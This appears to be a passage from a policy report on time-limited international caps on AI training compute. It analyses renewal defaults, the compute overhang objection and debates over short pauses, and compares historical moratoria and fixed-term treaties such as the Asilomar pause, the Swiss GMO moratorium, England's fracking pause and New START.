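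As a condition for lifting the cap, an absence of incidents is easier to check. A database that Finke cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, and malicious actors caused 211 of them. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose, and a quiet period under the cap is weak evidence about what would happen without it. A global development project would let governments trade speed for safety more easily, but it could become powerful compared with any single member state. If the condition required a particular country to join, that country could keep the cap in force by staying out.

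Signatories could also omit a relaxation condition. Under the general law of treaties, they could then end the agreement at any time if all consented, but a single state would find it much harder to leave. It could argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks one likely case would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

His recommendation combines four of the rows. The time limit forces a decision. The later specification, based on preparedness, is supposed to supply the accuracy that a date lacks. The withdrawal clause makes it easier for governments to sign. Most of this depends on whether the new organisation can write conditions that the signatories will accept within five years.

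### Deadlock at year five

Suppose that only the United States and China have a say, and that the evidence after five years is ambiguous. The United States wants to keep the cap and China wants to remove it. Neither can persuade the other.

When a change needs both governments' agreement, the side that prefers the default can get its way by refusing. If the cap expires unless both renew it, China can end it by refusing to renew. If the cap instead stays until both agree to relax it, as under the MIRI draft, the United States can keep it in place by refusing. The results would be the same if the countries swapped positions.

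The side that prefers the default can also demand concessions in return for its agreement. Under a renewal rule, China might agree to two more years in return for a higher cap or easier access to American chips. Under the MIRI rule, the United States could ask for something similar before it agreed to loosen the limits. The default therefore influences the terms of any compromise, even if it never takes effect.

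A cap's chance of surviving can depend heavily on whether both governments must agree to renew it or both must agree to relax it. Suppose each government has probability *p* of wanting to continue the cap at year five, and the two decide independently. If both must agree to renew, the cap continues with probability *p*². If both must agree to relax, the cap continues unless both want to end it, so the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)². With *p* at 50%, the cap survives 25% of the time under the first rule and 75% under the second. With *p* at 80%, the figures are 64% and 96%.

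Renewal becomes much less likely as the number of signatories grows, because all of them must agree. NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33. If each had an independent 95% chance of supporting renewal, the chance that all would agree would be 0.95³³, or about 18%. The true figure would be higher, because governments respond to the same evidence and pressure their allies. Even so, this is a good reason to adopt a variation Finke mentions, in which the agreement of a designated group of signatories is enough to move to the next phase.

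Finke's own default needs clearer wording. He writes that the agreement should end after five years, and then that the parties "may agree to extend the agreement by another 2 years, or terminate it". He does not explain what happens if they agree on neither. The first statement implies that the cap lapses, but a government that wanted to keep the cap could reply that termination also needs agreement. This dispute would arise just as companies were deciding whether to start large training runs. One more sentence in the treaty would prevent it.

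The better default depends largely on which mistake is harder to undo. *Pause For Thought* relays an argument that regulation usually stops bad things but predictably stops good things as well. An expiry date carries the opposite risk of letting bad things through. Governments that keep a cap too long can lift it the following year, having lost a year's benefits. If they let it lapse too early, they can bring it back, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. For the worst dangers, this favours continuing the cap by default. But a government that expects such a rule to trap it may never agree to a cap in the first place.

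### Why governments like fixed terms

Treaty makers often choose an end date to get reluctant governments to join. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2005) explains that governments negotiate without knowing how later events will change what the deal is worth to them. A government that foresees this may stay out. A fixed term works as a kind of insurance because it limits a bad deal to a few years.

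Koremenos's mathematical model implies that finite terms should be more common when states are more uncertain or more averse to risk, and less common when renegotiating is expensive. These predictions held up well when she tested them against real agreements. In a random sample described in her book *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a finite duration, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and over 80% of the economic ones. She notes that this seems to contradict a common view among scholars of international relations, that states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

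The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows how an end date can make a deal possible. It gave each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries expected to grow much more coffee and wanted room to do so. They might have fought indefinitely over permanent shares, but they could settle on temporary ones because the agreement had a limited term and would be renegotiated at the end.

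Governments bargaining over AI would have a similar problem. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, an article in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, argues that a state which expects to become more powerful gives something up when it accepts rules that are hard to leave. Finke puts China's models about seven months behind American ones. If China expected to close that gap, it would have reason to prefer a short agreement with an easy exit, and the United States might want to fix the terms while it was ahead.

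AI looks like an ideal case for a finite term if we consider only uncertainty, but a poor one if we consider the risks of renegotiation. If a coffee agreement lapses during difficult talks, prices fall for a while and the parties can sign a new deal the next year. If an AI cap lapses, the parties have to keep negotiating while they race each other to develop AI. The insurance that Koremenos describes also protects only the signatories, whereas people in every other country would share the danger of a lapse but have no say in the renewal.

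The domestic version is the sunset clause, which ends a law or government programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters usually argue that it forces legislators to re-examine the evidence and wins votes from doubters who would reject a permanent law. Outcomes at the deadline vary widely. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, with no vote to repeal it. The Patriot Act of 2001 also set expiry dates for many of its surveillance powers, but Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006.

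Sunset clauses can be rare even in a field that changes quickly. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation rules worldwide, finds them uncommon except in measures adopted in response to COVID-19. An expiry date suits an emergency that lawmakers expect to end, but most people who want to pause AI expect the danger to grow.

One American AI bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, contains a sunset clause. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy that ends seven years after the bill becomes law, unless Congress renews it. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and the model's parameters. Developers who failed to comply would face penalties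 of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require developers to submit to testing, but it would not impose a pause, because release would not depend on a good result. The programme is meant to collect evidence for a permanent law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight, and then update it at least once a year. If Congress had not acted after six years of updates, the testing would end too.

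The bill's sunset clause ends the programme but does not mention the separate ban on deploying systems without taking part in it. Read literally, the bill would keep the ban in force after the programme ended, when nobody could comply with it. A court would probably avoid that reading. In February 2026, AGORA, a database of AI legislation, listed the bill as proposed but not enacted. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

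### The overhang objection

Probably the best-known argument against temporary pauses is that they create an overhang. During a pause, chips would improve, companies would keep building data centres and collecting data, and researchers would keep finding better methods. Developers would then make up the missed progress in one jump when the pause ended, making the most dangerous period shorter and more abrupt.

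Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, gave this objection particular weight because she thinks safety researchers learn by trying a method on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and adjusting, and a sudden jump interrupts that process. She also expected little progress during the pause itself, and pointed to earlier research that started from theory as evidence. She described one prominent programme, which Stuart Russell began in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern AI, and thought the central argument of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had aged badly.

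That comparison looks weak for a pause that began now. The early theorists had no capable models to study, but researchers under Finke's cap would probably still have all the existing ones. Belrose's argument is stronger for dangers that appear only in models more capable than today's.

The size of the jump depends heavily on the cap. Suppose the largest training runs before a pause use 10²⁶ FLOP and the agreement sets the cap at 10²⁴, as in the MIRI draft. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, so it would fall to about a quarter in five years. A company with an unchanged budget could start a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the day the cap expired, 400 times the largest run allowed the day before. After a two-year extension, the factor would be about 700. With a cap at 10²⁶, the five-year jump would be only fourfold, but the pause would also have restricted training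 much less.

Better methods would still make models more capable under the cap. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a run at the lower cap would match the pre-pause frontier after a little over four years. Developers would use most of these methods during the pause, so the methods would add little to the jump at the end. But for most of a five-year term, the newest legal models would be weaker than those built before the pause, and reviewers would learn little from them about the next generation. Methods would probably also improve more slowly, because researchers could not test their ideas at large scale, and that would lengthen this period.

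Finke adds to the objection that a developer who knows the end date can order chips for delivery in the final year and have everything ready. A fixed date is easy to plan around for the same reason it is easy to verify. Governments could extend the agreement to cover these preparations, but he expects this to make the agreement harder to enforce.

Some of these problems have technical fixes. Governments could limit chips as well as training, as the MIRI researchers propose, though this would require much more intrusive controls. They could also phase out the cap. Finke imagines raising it gradually once conditions are met, but if the agreement simply expires, the whole limit ends at once. A treaty could let the cap rise tenfold each year after the end date, which would spread a 400-fold jump over about three years. Drafters would still have a fixed date, and developers and testers would get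 back some of the smaller steps.

Such a fix would not satisfy Belrose, who also opposes a pause that works worldwide. She fears that a global government strong enough to enforce one would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny.

Another reply is that the extra time is worth having even with a jump at the end. Leicht, a critic of pauses, thinks AI is going fairly well at present, partly because there is little unused compute. He treats a pause as a fresh draw from the possible ways AI could develop, which would be a bad bet if the current situation is better than average. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) responds that people would use a pause to improve the situation, and that they would have a commercial reason to do so, since making the systems safe would unlock their economic value.

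Leicht conceded in a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* that this was fair, but he doubted that the finances and companies behind today's AI would survive a pause. If he is right, the overhang might be smaller than calculated above, because companies that went bankrupt would stop buying chips. But nobody could be sure who would own the existing chips when the pause ended, or how careful the new owners would be.

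### Is a two-year pause worth having?

David Manheim and Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, both wanted a long moratorium with international enforcement. In the comments under a post by Bensinger during the *AI Pause Debate 2023*, they disagreed about whether a short pause would be better than nothing.

In his post, Bensinger had called a voluntary, temporary moratorium an obviously good idea that didn't go far enough. Manheim replied that he agreed with Belrose about temporary pauses. He couldn't see how six months or two years would help unless disaster was closer than that. He expected companies to work on separate improvements during the pause and combine them afterwards, but the build-up of hardware worried him more. Companies confident that the pause would last six months would keep building data centres and preparing data. Under a regulator that might never approve their next model,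 they would have to consider that the money could be wasted.

This qualifies the overhang objection. The incentive to stockpile comes from confidence about the end date, so a pause with a real chance of renewal should lead to less stockpiling than one everybody expects to lapse.

Bensinger was not persuaded. He thought that if catastrophe was three years away, researchers had no realistic chance of solving alignment in time, whether progress was smooth or sudden, so a more abrupt jump would do almost no additional harm. Even if a two-year pause delayed the catastrophe by only six months, governments would have six more months to step in, and the first pause might make a longer one politically conceivable.

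Manheim answered with a hypothetical example in which people have a 50% chance of keeping AI under control with three years of ordinary progress, but only a 10% chance with a two-year pause followed by 18 months of faster progress. The pause adds six months but lowers the chance of control by 40 percentage points. He accepted that someone who was 99.95% sure of doom might still choose the extra six months, but he didn't understand how anyone could be that confident in a prediction.

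Both could be reasoning correctly from their own estimates. Suppose a long moratorium would succeed 90% of the time, and let *q* be the extra chance of getting one because of the short pause. With Manheim's figures, the short pause is worthwhile if 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) exceeds 0.5, which requires *q* to be above 50%. For someone who puts the chance of success at 1% without a pause and zero after one that lapses, *q* only has to exceed about 1.1%. A pessimist should therefore accept a short pause even if it is unlikely to lead to a long moratorium, while someone with Manheim's estimates should want good evidence that it would.

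Manheim doubted that it would. He argued that governments would need a lot of new evidence to justify a stronger response after a pause expired, but there would be less of it because progress had slowed. They would either extend the pause without further evidence or wait for a jump in capabilities, when it might be too late to respond. He was more hopeful about a pause of several years with built-in review, during which people might find a path to safety, or conclude that they needed much longer or that it was impossible. In general, though, he expected governments to take years to react unless they already had a plan they could carry out.

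## What happened to earlier moratoria and fixed-term treaties

Barnett and Manheim were both predicting what governments do when a restriction comes up for renewal, a decision governments have faced many times with other technologies. Barnett sorted earlier moratoria into two groups. Scientists or officials soon lifted those in the first group, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, the 2014 pause on "gain-of-function" experiments with viruses, and a partial halt to genetic screening that the US Food and Drug Administration imposed in 2013. Those in the second group became indefinite bans. His examples were the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which governments wrote into a treaty in 1963, and the many bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children would inherit.

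Barnett sorted the cases by how they ended, so his groups can't be used to predict how a new pause would end. The record doesn't support very well either of the assumptions that supporters of a time-limited pause usually make: that it will stay temporary, and that the review will supply the evidence for the next decision.

Even Barnett's own examples don't fit neatly into his two groups. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. But the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb in history. The 1963 treaty followed another intense round of tests and still allowed underground testing. So the moratorium collapsed, and part of it later became law.

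Barnett also cited Germany, where a very short pause became permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the German government took its oldest reactors offline for three months while experts checked all 17. The Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants had better protection against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament then voted to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. The technical evidence arrived on time and was fairly reassuring, but politicians were deciding the broader question of whether Germany should accept the remaining risk at all.

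### Pauses that scientists wanted to end

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by splicing together DNA from different organisms. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Berg's group feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease or cancer. They set no end date, but asked scientists to wait until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading.

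That "or" mattered because when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, they had ideas about containment but almost no experimental data on the hazards. They agreed that most of the work could resume after a seven-month pause, with stricter precautions where the suspected risk was higher, while researchers continued to hold off on the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which a team then took more than a year to develop. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

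Much of the evidence on safety came only after the pause. In a maximum-containment laboratory, NIH scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. Their results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The experiment was one of the two kinds that Berg's group had asked everyone to defer, so nobody could have obtained this result while honouring the pause. The NIH loosened its guidelines several times as experience accumulated, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed no special approval.

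The Asilomar moratorium is an encouraging precedent for AI, but an unusual one. The scientists who called the pause wanted to do the experiments themselves, so they had a strong professional interest in finding a way to restart. They could also run the dangerous test on a very small scale in a sealed building. Hardly anyone at Asilomar was sceptical of the research as a whole.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA work for three months, and appointed a board of ordinary residents to study the question. The board needed more time, so the council extended the pause. Early in 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead with some safeguards beyond the NIH's, and the council agreed. The pause gave the residents enough time to question experts from both sides and decide which risks their city would accept,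 though they produced no new science.

The American pauses on gain-of-function research took longer. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new or stronger properties, and the disputed ones might make a dangerous virus spread more easily. In January 2012, after two teams had altered bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year.

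The government's own pause began in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air, and asked privately funded researchers to stop such work voluntarily. The freeze would last until the government adopted a new policy, so officials could end it by adopting one, regardless of the scientific evidence.

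The US government commissioned a serious review of gain-of-function research, led by a federal advisory board on biosecurity. The National Academies held public meetings, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a risk-benefit assessment of more than a thousand pages in 2016. Gryphon could compare the experiments with one another and with work on ordinary viruses, but it had too little reliable data on human error in laboratories to estimate the absolute chance of an outbreak. The advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was worrying enough to need extra oversight.

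The funding freeze did not cause this gap in the evidence. Laboratories working with dangerous germs were still operating, and the government could have used the pause to collect much better records of their accidents. Instead, it mainly wrote a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals one at a time. The health department adopted this framework in December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day, after a little over three years.

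The procedure settled the argument only briefly. Reviewers examined only a handful of projects under the framework, and in 2023 the advisory board recommended widening it. The government published a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again and to write a replacement policy within 120 days. Barnett put the 2014 pause among the moratoria that ended quickly, which was right in 2023, but the 2025 suspension makes it look more like the first of a series.

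### The evidence came and the restriction stayed

Switzerland combined a fixed-term moratorium with a well-funded research programme. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Shortly afterwards, the government commissioned a 12 million Swiss franc national research programme on the benefits and risks of releasing such plants. The moratorium did not cover research, so scientists could plant genetically modified wheat in small experimental fields.

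Field research was legal but expensive. Vandals damaged one of the wheat trials in 2008. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues at ETH Zurich later calculated that for every franc spent on the wheat research itself, the researchers and the authorities spent another 78 centimes on security, 31 on biosafety and 17 on official oversight, which more than doubled the cost of each result. Even when a restriction exempts research, a hostile setting can make evidence slow to collect.

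Parliament extended the moratorium, which was due to end in 2010, for three years, partly because the programme's results weren't ready. When the results arrived in August 2012, the researchers had found no health or environmental risk from genetic modification as such, and thought that modified and conventional crops could coexist in Switzerland. They expected the varieties then available to bring Swiss farmers only modest economic gains.

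That December, parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2017. It has since extended it to 2021, 2025 and 2030, for a total of five extensions. If the moratorium ends in 2030 as scheduled, the original five-year measure will have lasted 25 years.

The Swiss parliament had some grounds for extending the moratorium despite the research, which had found little danger but also little benefit. Consumers remained sceptical, and many farmers had little to lose from the moratorium because they saw commercial value in selling food from a country without genetically modified crops. By 2012, legislators who had wanted proof of safety in 2005 had reason to change position, but the findings gave no such reason to those who wanted to protect that brand. More recently, the debate has turned to newer gene-editing methods, which the original programme was not designed to assess. Each extension let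 parliament postpone a decision that few voters were demanding.

The whaling moratorium has no expiry date, but its drafters set a deadline for a scientific assessment. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, voted to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The motion passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than the three-quarters majority needed to change the limits. The Commission promised to keep the measure under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to carry out a comprehensive assessment and consider setting other limits.

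The assessment was late for most whale stocks, but the Commission's Scientific Committee did solve the main problem of how to set a safe catch when nobody knows exactly how many whales there are. Its Revised Management Procedure calculates a catch limit from past catches and from population estimates based on sighting surveys. It allows no catch from a stock that appears to be below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it in hundred-year simulations of whale populations, including some in which the population estimates were badly wrong or the catch records incomplete. The moratorium did not prevent the collection of the data that the procedure needs, because surveys can continue while whaling stops.

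The committee recommended the procedure in 1992. When the Commission declined to adopt it the following year, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but would not use it until members had also agreed on rules for inspection and observers, and those talks broke down in 2006. Some governments had always distrusted the whaling industry, with good reason, since the Soviet Union had hidden enormous illegal catches for decades. Others had come to oppose commercial whaling on principle, so no improvement to a catch formula could change their minds.

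The three-quarters rule lets just over a quarter of the members keep the limits at zero, much as either superpower could keep the limits in place under the MIRI draft. But the most recent serious attempt to loosen the moratorium would have failed under simple majority rule as well. In 2018, Japan proposed a route back to limited commercial whaling and lost by 27 votes to 41. The members' views on whaling had changed, partly because governments opposed to it had joined the Commission.

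Governments that opposed the whaling moratorium found ways around it. Norway lodged an objection, which exempted it from the zero catch limits under the Commission's rules, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation. Japan hunted under scientific research permits for three decades, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Most countries had little to gain from whaling, so these exits did not end the regime. A restriction on something as valuable as frontier AI might not last if one of the leading countries left.

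### How England's fracking pause limited its own review

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into shale at high pressure to crack the rock and release gas. The pressure can make nearby faults slip and cause earthquakes. After a well in Lancashire set off a magnitude 2.3 tremor in 2011, the British government stopped fracking for about a year and a half and commissioned technical reviews. It then let fracking resume under a "traffic light" rule that required operators to suspend pumping after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more.

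Only one company used this permission. Cuadrilla fracked two wells at Preston New Road, near Blackpool, in 2018 and 2019, and fracking the second caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9. In November 2019 ministers announced a new pause in England, without setting an end date or a timetable for a review. Exploration could proceed only if the science showed that it was safe, sustainable and minimally disruptive to people nearby, according to the UK government's *Scientific review of shale gas launched* (2022).

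Russia's invasion of Ukraine prompted the review. In April 2022, the business secretary, Kwarteng (2022), wrote to the British Geological Survey to commission a short report. He asked six questions, including whether new techniques could reduce the tremors, whether researchers could now predict them with confidence, and whether sites outside Lancashire might be much safer. He wanted the answers within three months, from a desk exercise with no new test wells or further seismic monitoring.

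The reviewers could therefore only assess work that others had already published. Baptie, Segou and colleagues (2022), in *Recent scientific advances in the understanding of induced seismicity from hydraulic fracturing*, found that machine learning could pick out many small earthquakes that older methods had missed, and that forecasting models built for natural earthquakes showed some promise when adapted to fracking. But predicting the timing and size of large tremors was still an unsolved problem. Methods that estimate the largest likely tremor from the volume of injected fluid underestimated it at Preston New Road.

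The main problem in comparing the UK with other countries was that companies had fracked only three shale wells in the UK, too few for Baptie and colleagues to calculate a meaningful earthquake rate. In the United States and Canada, about 1% of fracked wells are linked to earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, although in some areas more than 30% of wells are linked to induced earthquakes. None of the three UK wells caused an earthquake of magnitude 3 or more, but the chance of that result would be 97% if the true rate were 1%, and still 34% if it were 30%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an operator would need about 300 wells without such an earthquake, even if each well counted as an independent test.

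The pause itself prevented the collection of some of the data that the review needed. Geologists cannot always find dangerous faults in advance, even with a three-dimensional survey of the rock. At Preston New Road, the survey did not show the faults that produced the largest tremors, and small tremors revealed a fault only once fracking was under way. Desk research could not find such faults at a new site, and the pause prohibited the fracking that might have revealed them.

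But most of the shortage predated the pause. The industry had taken eight years to frack the three wells, all before November 2019, and at that rate would have needed about 800 years to reach 300. The strict traffic-light limit and local opposition had already kept the industry tiny. Some of the missing data also did not depend on fracking. Baptie and colleagues wanted better maps of faults and more measurements of stress and fluid pressure in other shale basins, which geologists can get from surveys and ordinary boreholes. Companies had little reason to explore sites they might never be allowed to use, but the government could have paid for this work during the pause. It did not, and Kwarteng's instructions ruled the work out for the review.

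The Survey delivered its report on 5 July, but the government did not publish it until 22 September (British Geological Survey, *Scientific report published*, 2022). By then Liz Truss had become prime minister. Her new business secretary, Jacob Rees-Mogg, lifted the pause on the day of publication. According to UK Parliament's *Energy Update* (2022), the government accepted that forecasting was still a challenge and argued that the country needed more exploratory sites to gather data. It also said that "tolerating a higher degree of risk and disturbance" was in the national interest, given the war and the price of gas.

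The London School of Economics' *Statement in response to UK government decision to lift the moratorium* objected that the decision did not seem to follow from the review. Ministers had introduced the pause after the regulator, the Oil and Gas Authority, concluded that it could not rule out tremors large enough to damage buildings. The Survey had found no conclusive evidence that anyone could now rule them out.

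Truss's government fell within weeks. On 27 October Grant Shapps (2022), the next business secretary, restored the pause, citing the same Geological Survey report. The government would presume against any new fracking until there was "compelling new evidence" on predicting and managing the tremors. Drill or Drop's *IGas hints at legal action as government issues new WMS on fracking* (2022) reported the reversal and a gas company's hint that it might take legal action.

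Ministers had thus used the same findings to reach opposite decisions five weeks apart, with Rees-Mogg treating the lack of data as a reason to drill and Shapps as a reason not to. Both positions are coherent, but they differ over who should bear the burden of proof, which the geologists could not settle. Some of the evidence needed to meet Shapps's condition can only come from domestic fracking, because geology varies too much from place to place for foreign wells to supply all of it. An exemption for a few closely monitored test wells would have dealt with this problem, although people living near them would have had to accept the risk.

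The pause is now in its eighth year. It is a policy, not a statute, so a future government could drop it as easily as Truss's did. Friends of the Earth's *Tell the Prime Minister to make the fracking ban permanent* makes this point in its campaign for a law, and notes that the Reform party has promised to "drill baby drill" if it wins the next election. *Energy Independence Bill* (Holder, 2026) reports that the government introduced a bill on 4 November 2026 that would block fracking permanently. Lower-volume fracking may remain legal, because ministers confirmed in September that they would not ban it (Hayhurst, 2026, *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*).

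If the bill passes, fracking will join Barnett's group of lasting bans without the evidence Shapps asked for. The reason would be largely political. One side has promised to reverse the ban, so the other wants to make that hard to do. When ministers can lift a pause with a single statement, its supporters have a strong motive to replace it with something permanent.

### Two nuclear treaties with end dates

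Most of these moratoria were not treaties. Finke examined eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The treaties mainly described how a dissatisfied country could leave. They are therefore poor precedents for a compute cap that ends when a safety condition is met, though several did have fixed terms.

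The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. Its members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted unlimited duration, but Italy and some other countries did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently without knowing how the bargain would work out. The fixed term gave them the kind of insurance that Koremenos describes and helped persuade them to join.

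The treaty also had an unusual requirement that members hold a conference after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They could not choose to end it immediately. Members who wanted it to lapse would have had to argue for one short, final extension. No single country could end the treaty by refusing to agree, whereas one apparently could under Finke's proposal.

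By the 1995 conference, members had 25 years of mixed evidence. Far fewer countries had nuclear weapons than many people had feared in the 1960s, and South Africa had dismantled its small arsenal and joined the treaty. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a large secret weapons programme, and in 1993 North Korea had announced its withdrawal, then suspended the decision. Most members saw these failures as a reason to strengthen inspections rather than abandon the treaty.

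The argument at the conference was more about leverage than about whether the treaty worked. Some non-nuclear countries preferred a series of fixed terms because the nuclear powers would have to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. The nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension and in return offered a package that included a promise to complete a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996, stronger reviews every five years and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995 without a vote because a majority would clearly have supported it.

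The states that gave up their leverage by agreeing to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 got less than they had hoped for. Governments signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Review conferences have continued. Those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement on a substantive final document, but the treaty stayed in force each time. Changing the treaty's term from fixed to indefinite protected the restriction but made the reviews much less useful for bargaining.

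New START, an agreement between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was to last ten years, and the two presidents could extend it by no more than five. It gave each country something close to a continuous review, with regular exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases.

The extension nearly didn't happen. The first Trump administration wanted China to join the talks and Russia to accept a wider freeze on warheads. A new American president took office on 20 January 2021, and the United States and Russia completed a full five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. If the treaty had been due to expire a month earlier, before the change of president, its limits might well have ended then.

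Verification under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down years before the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging that the United States was not complying, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding data. For the treaty's last three years, each government had to rely mainly on satellites and its own intelligence to judge what the other was doing. The treaty allowed only one extension, which had already been used, so the two countries would have needed a new treaty to keep binding limits, at a time when relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cold War.

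Finke's scheme for AI has a similar structure, with one fixed term and one extension. It would work well if the signatories were on good terms at the end, as the United States and Russia were when they negotiated New START in 2010. They had let an older treaty, START, run out in December 2009, and went 14 months without binding inspections before the new one took effect. Nothing terrible happened in that time, largely because neither side could build many missiles that quickly or wanted to. AI developers could produce several generations of models in 14 months.

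The stated length of a treaty is a weak guide to how long it lasts. Finke recounts that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and guns of future warships much as a compute cap would limit future models, ran for a minimum term of about 14 years. It would have continued after that, but any signatory could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan did. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with a term of 25 years, is still in force after 56.

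### Comparing the cases

| Restriction | Original end point | Did the evidence arrive? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | When scientists understood the hazards or could contain them | Mostly after the pause | Ended after seven months; guidelines replaced it |
| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy | In part; data on accidents stayed poor | Ended after three years; new suspension ordered in 2025 |
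| German reactor moratorium, 2011 | Three months | Yes, and fairly reassuring | Became a permanent phase-out |
| Swiss moratorium on modified crops, 2005 | Five years | Yes, in 2012; little danger and little benefit | Five extensions, now to 2030 |
| Commercial whaling moratorium, 1982 | None; assessment due by 1990 | Yes, though late | Still in force; three whaling countries hunt outside it |
| English fracking pause, 2019 | When the science showed it was safe | No | Lifted for five weeks, then restored; bill for a permanent ban |
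| NPT, 1970 | 25 years | Yes, but mixed | Became indefinite in 1995 |
| New START, 2011 | Ten years | Less and less after 2020 | One extension, then expired in 2026 |

None of the four restrictions in the table with a set end date ended on that date. The shorter pauses by flu researchers and the city of Cambridge also lasted longer than planned. A government that agrees to a five-year cap on AI should therefore treat five years as the shortest likely duration if the cap remains popular. Extension is not certain, however. The US ban on assault weapons lapsed on schedule in 2004, and the United States and Russia extended New START only two days before its first deadline.

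Better evidence does not seem to have decided many of these cases. The Swiss, the Germans and the Whaling Commission all received roughly the technical answer they had asked for, and the restrictions stayed. The recombinant DNA pause ended before most of the technical questions had been answered, but its participants had a procedure they could accept, in which precautions were loosened as results came in. The gain-of-function pause also ended with a procedure. Decision-makers may find it easier to agree on how to handle an uncertain risk than on how large it is.

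Another explanation for the pattern is who stood to gain from keeping or ending each moratorium. Biologists badly wanted to resume recombinant DNA research and had the standing to negotiate for it. Swiss farmers could sell their crops as free of genetic modification, and most members of the Whaling Commission had no whaling industry. Frontier AI developers would have much more to gain from ending a cap than any of these groups had, and far more money to spend on lobbying. On this account, an AI pause would be more likely to lapse early than the Swiss moratorium, even with the same wording. But AI could also alarm or displace far more people than modified wheat has, and those people could vote to keep the pause.

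Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. The sample also probably includes too few temporary restrictions that stayed temporary, because people tend to remember moratoria that caused a long fight or a famous success, and historians have little to write about a small pause that quietly lapsed. Several cases are also sequences of decisions, so the count depends on where one starts. England's first fracking pause ended in 2012 after a review, much as its supporters had promised, and a list that stopped there would make review look much more reliable.

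## What a review body could check

The geologists who reviewed England's fracking pause had three months and worked from other people's papers, with no chance to drill. Governments could give the reviewers of an AI restriction far better access, including to chips, unreleased models and the people who build those models. Even then, reviewers could answer some questions much better than others. Inspectors can count chips fairly reliably, but nobody has a good way to measure whether a society is ready for the AI those chips could be used to build.

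### Compliance

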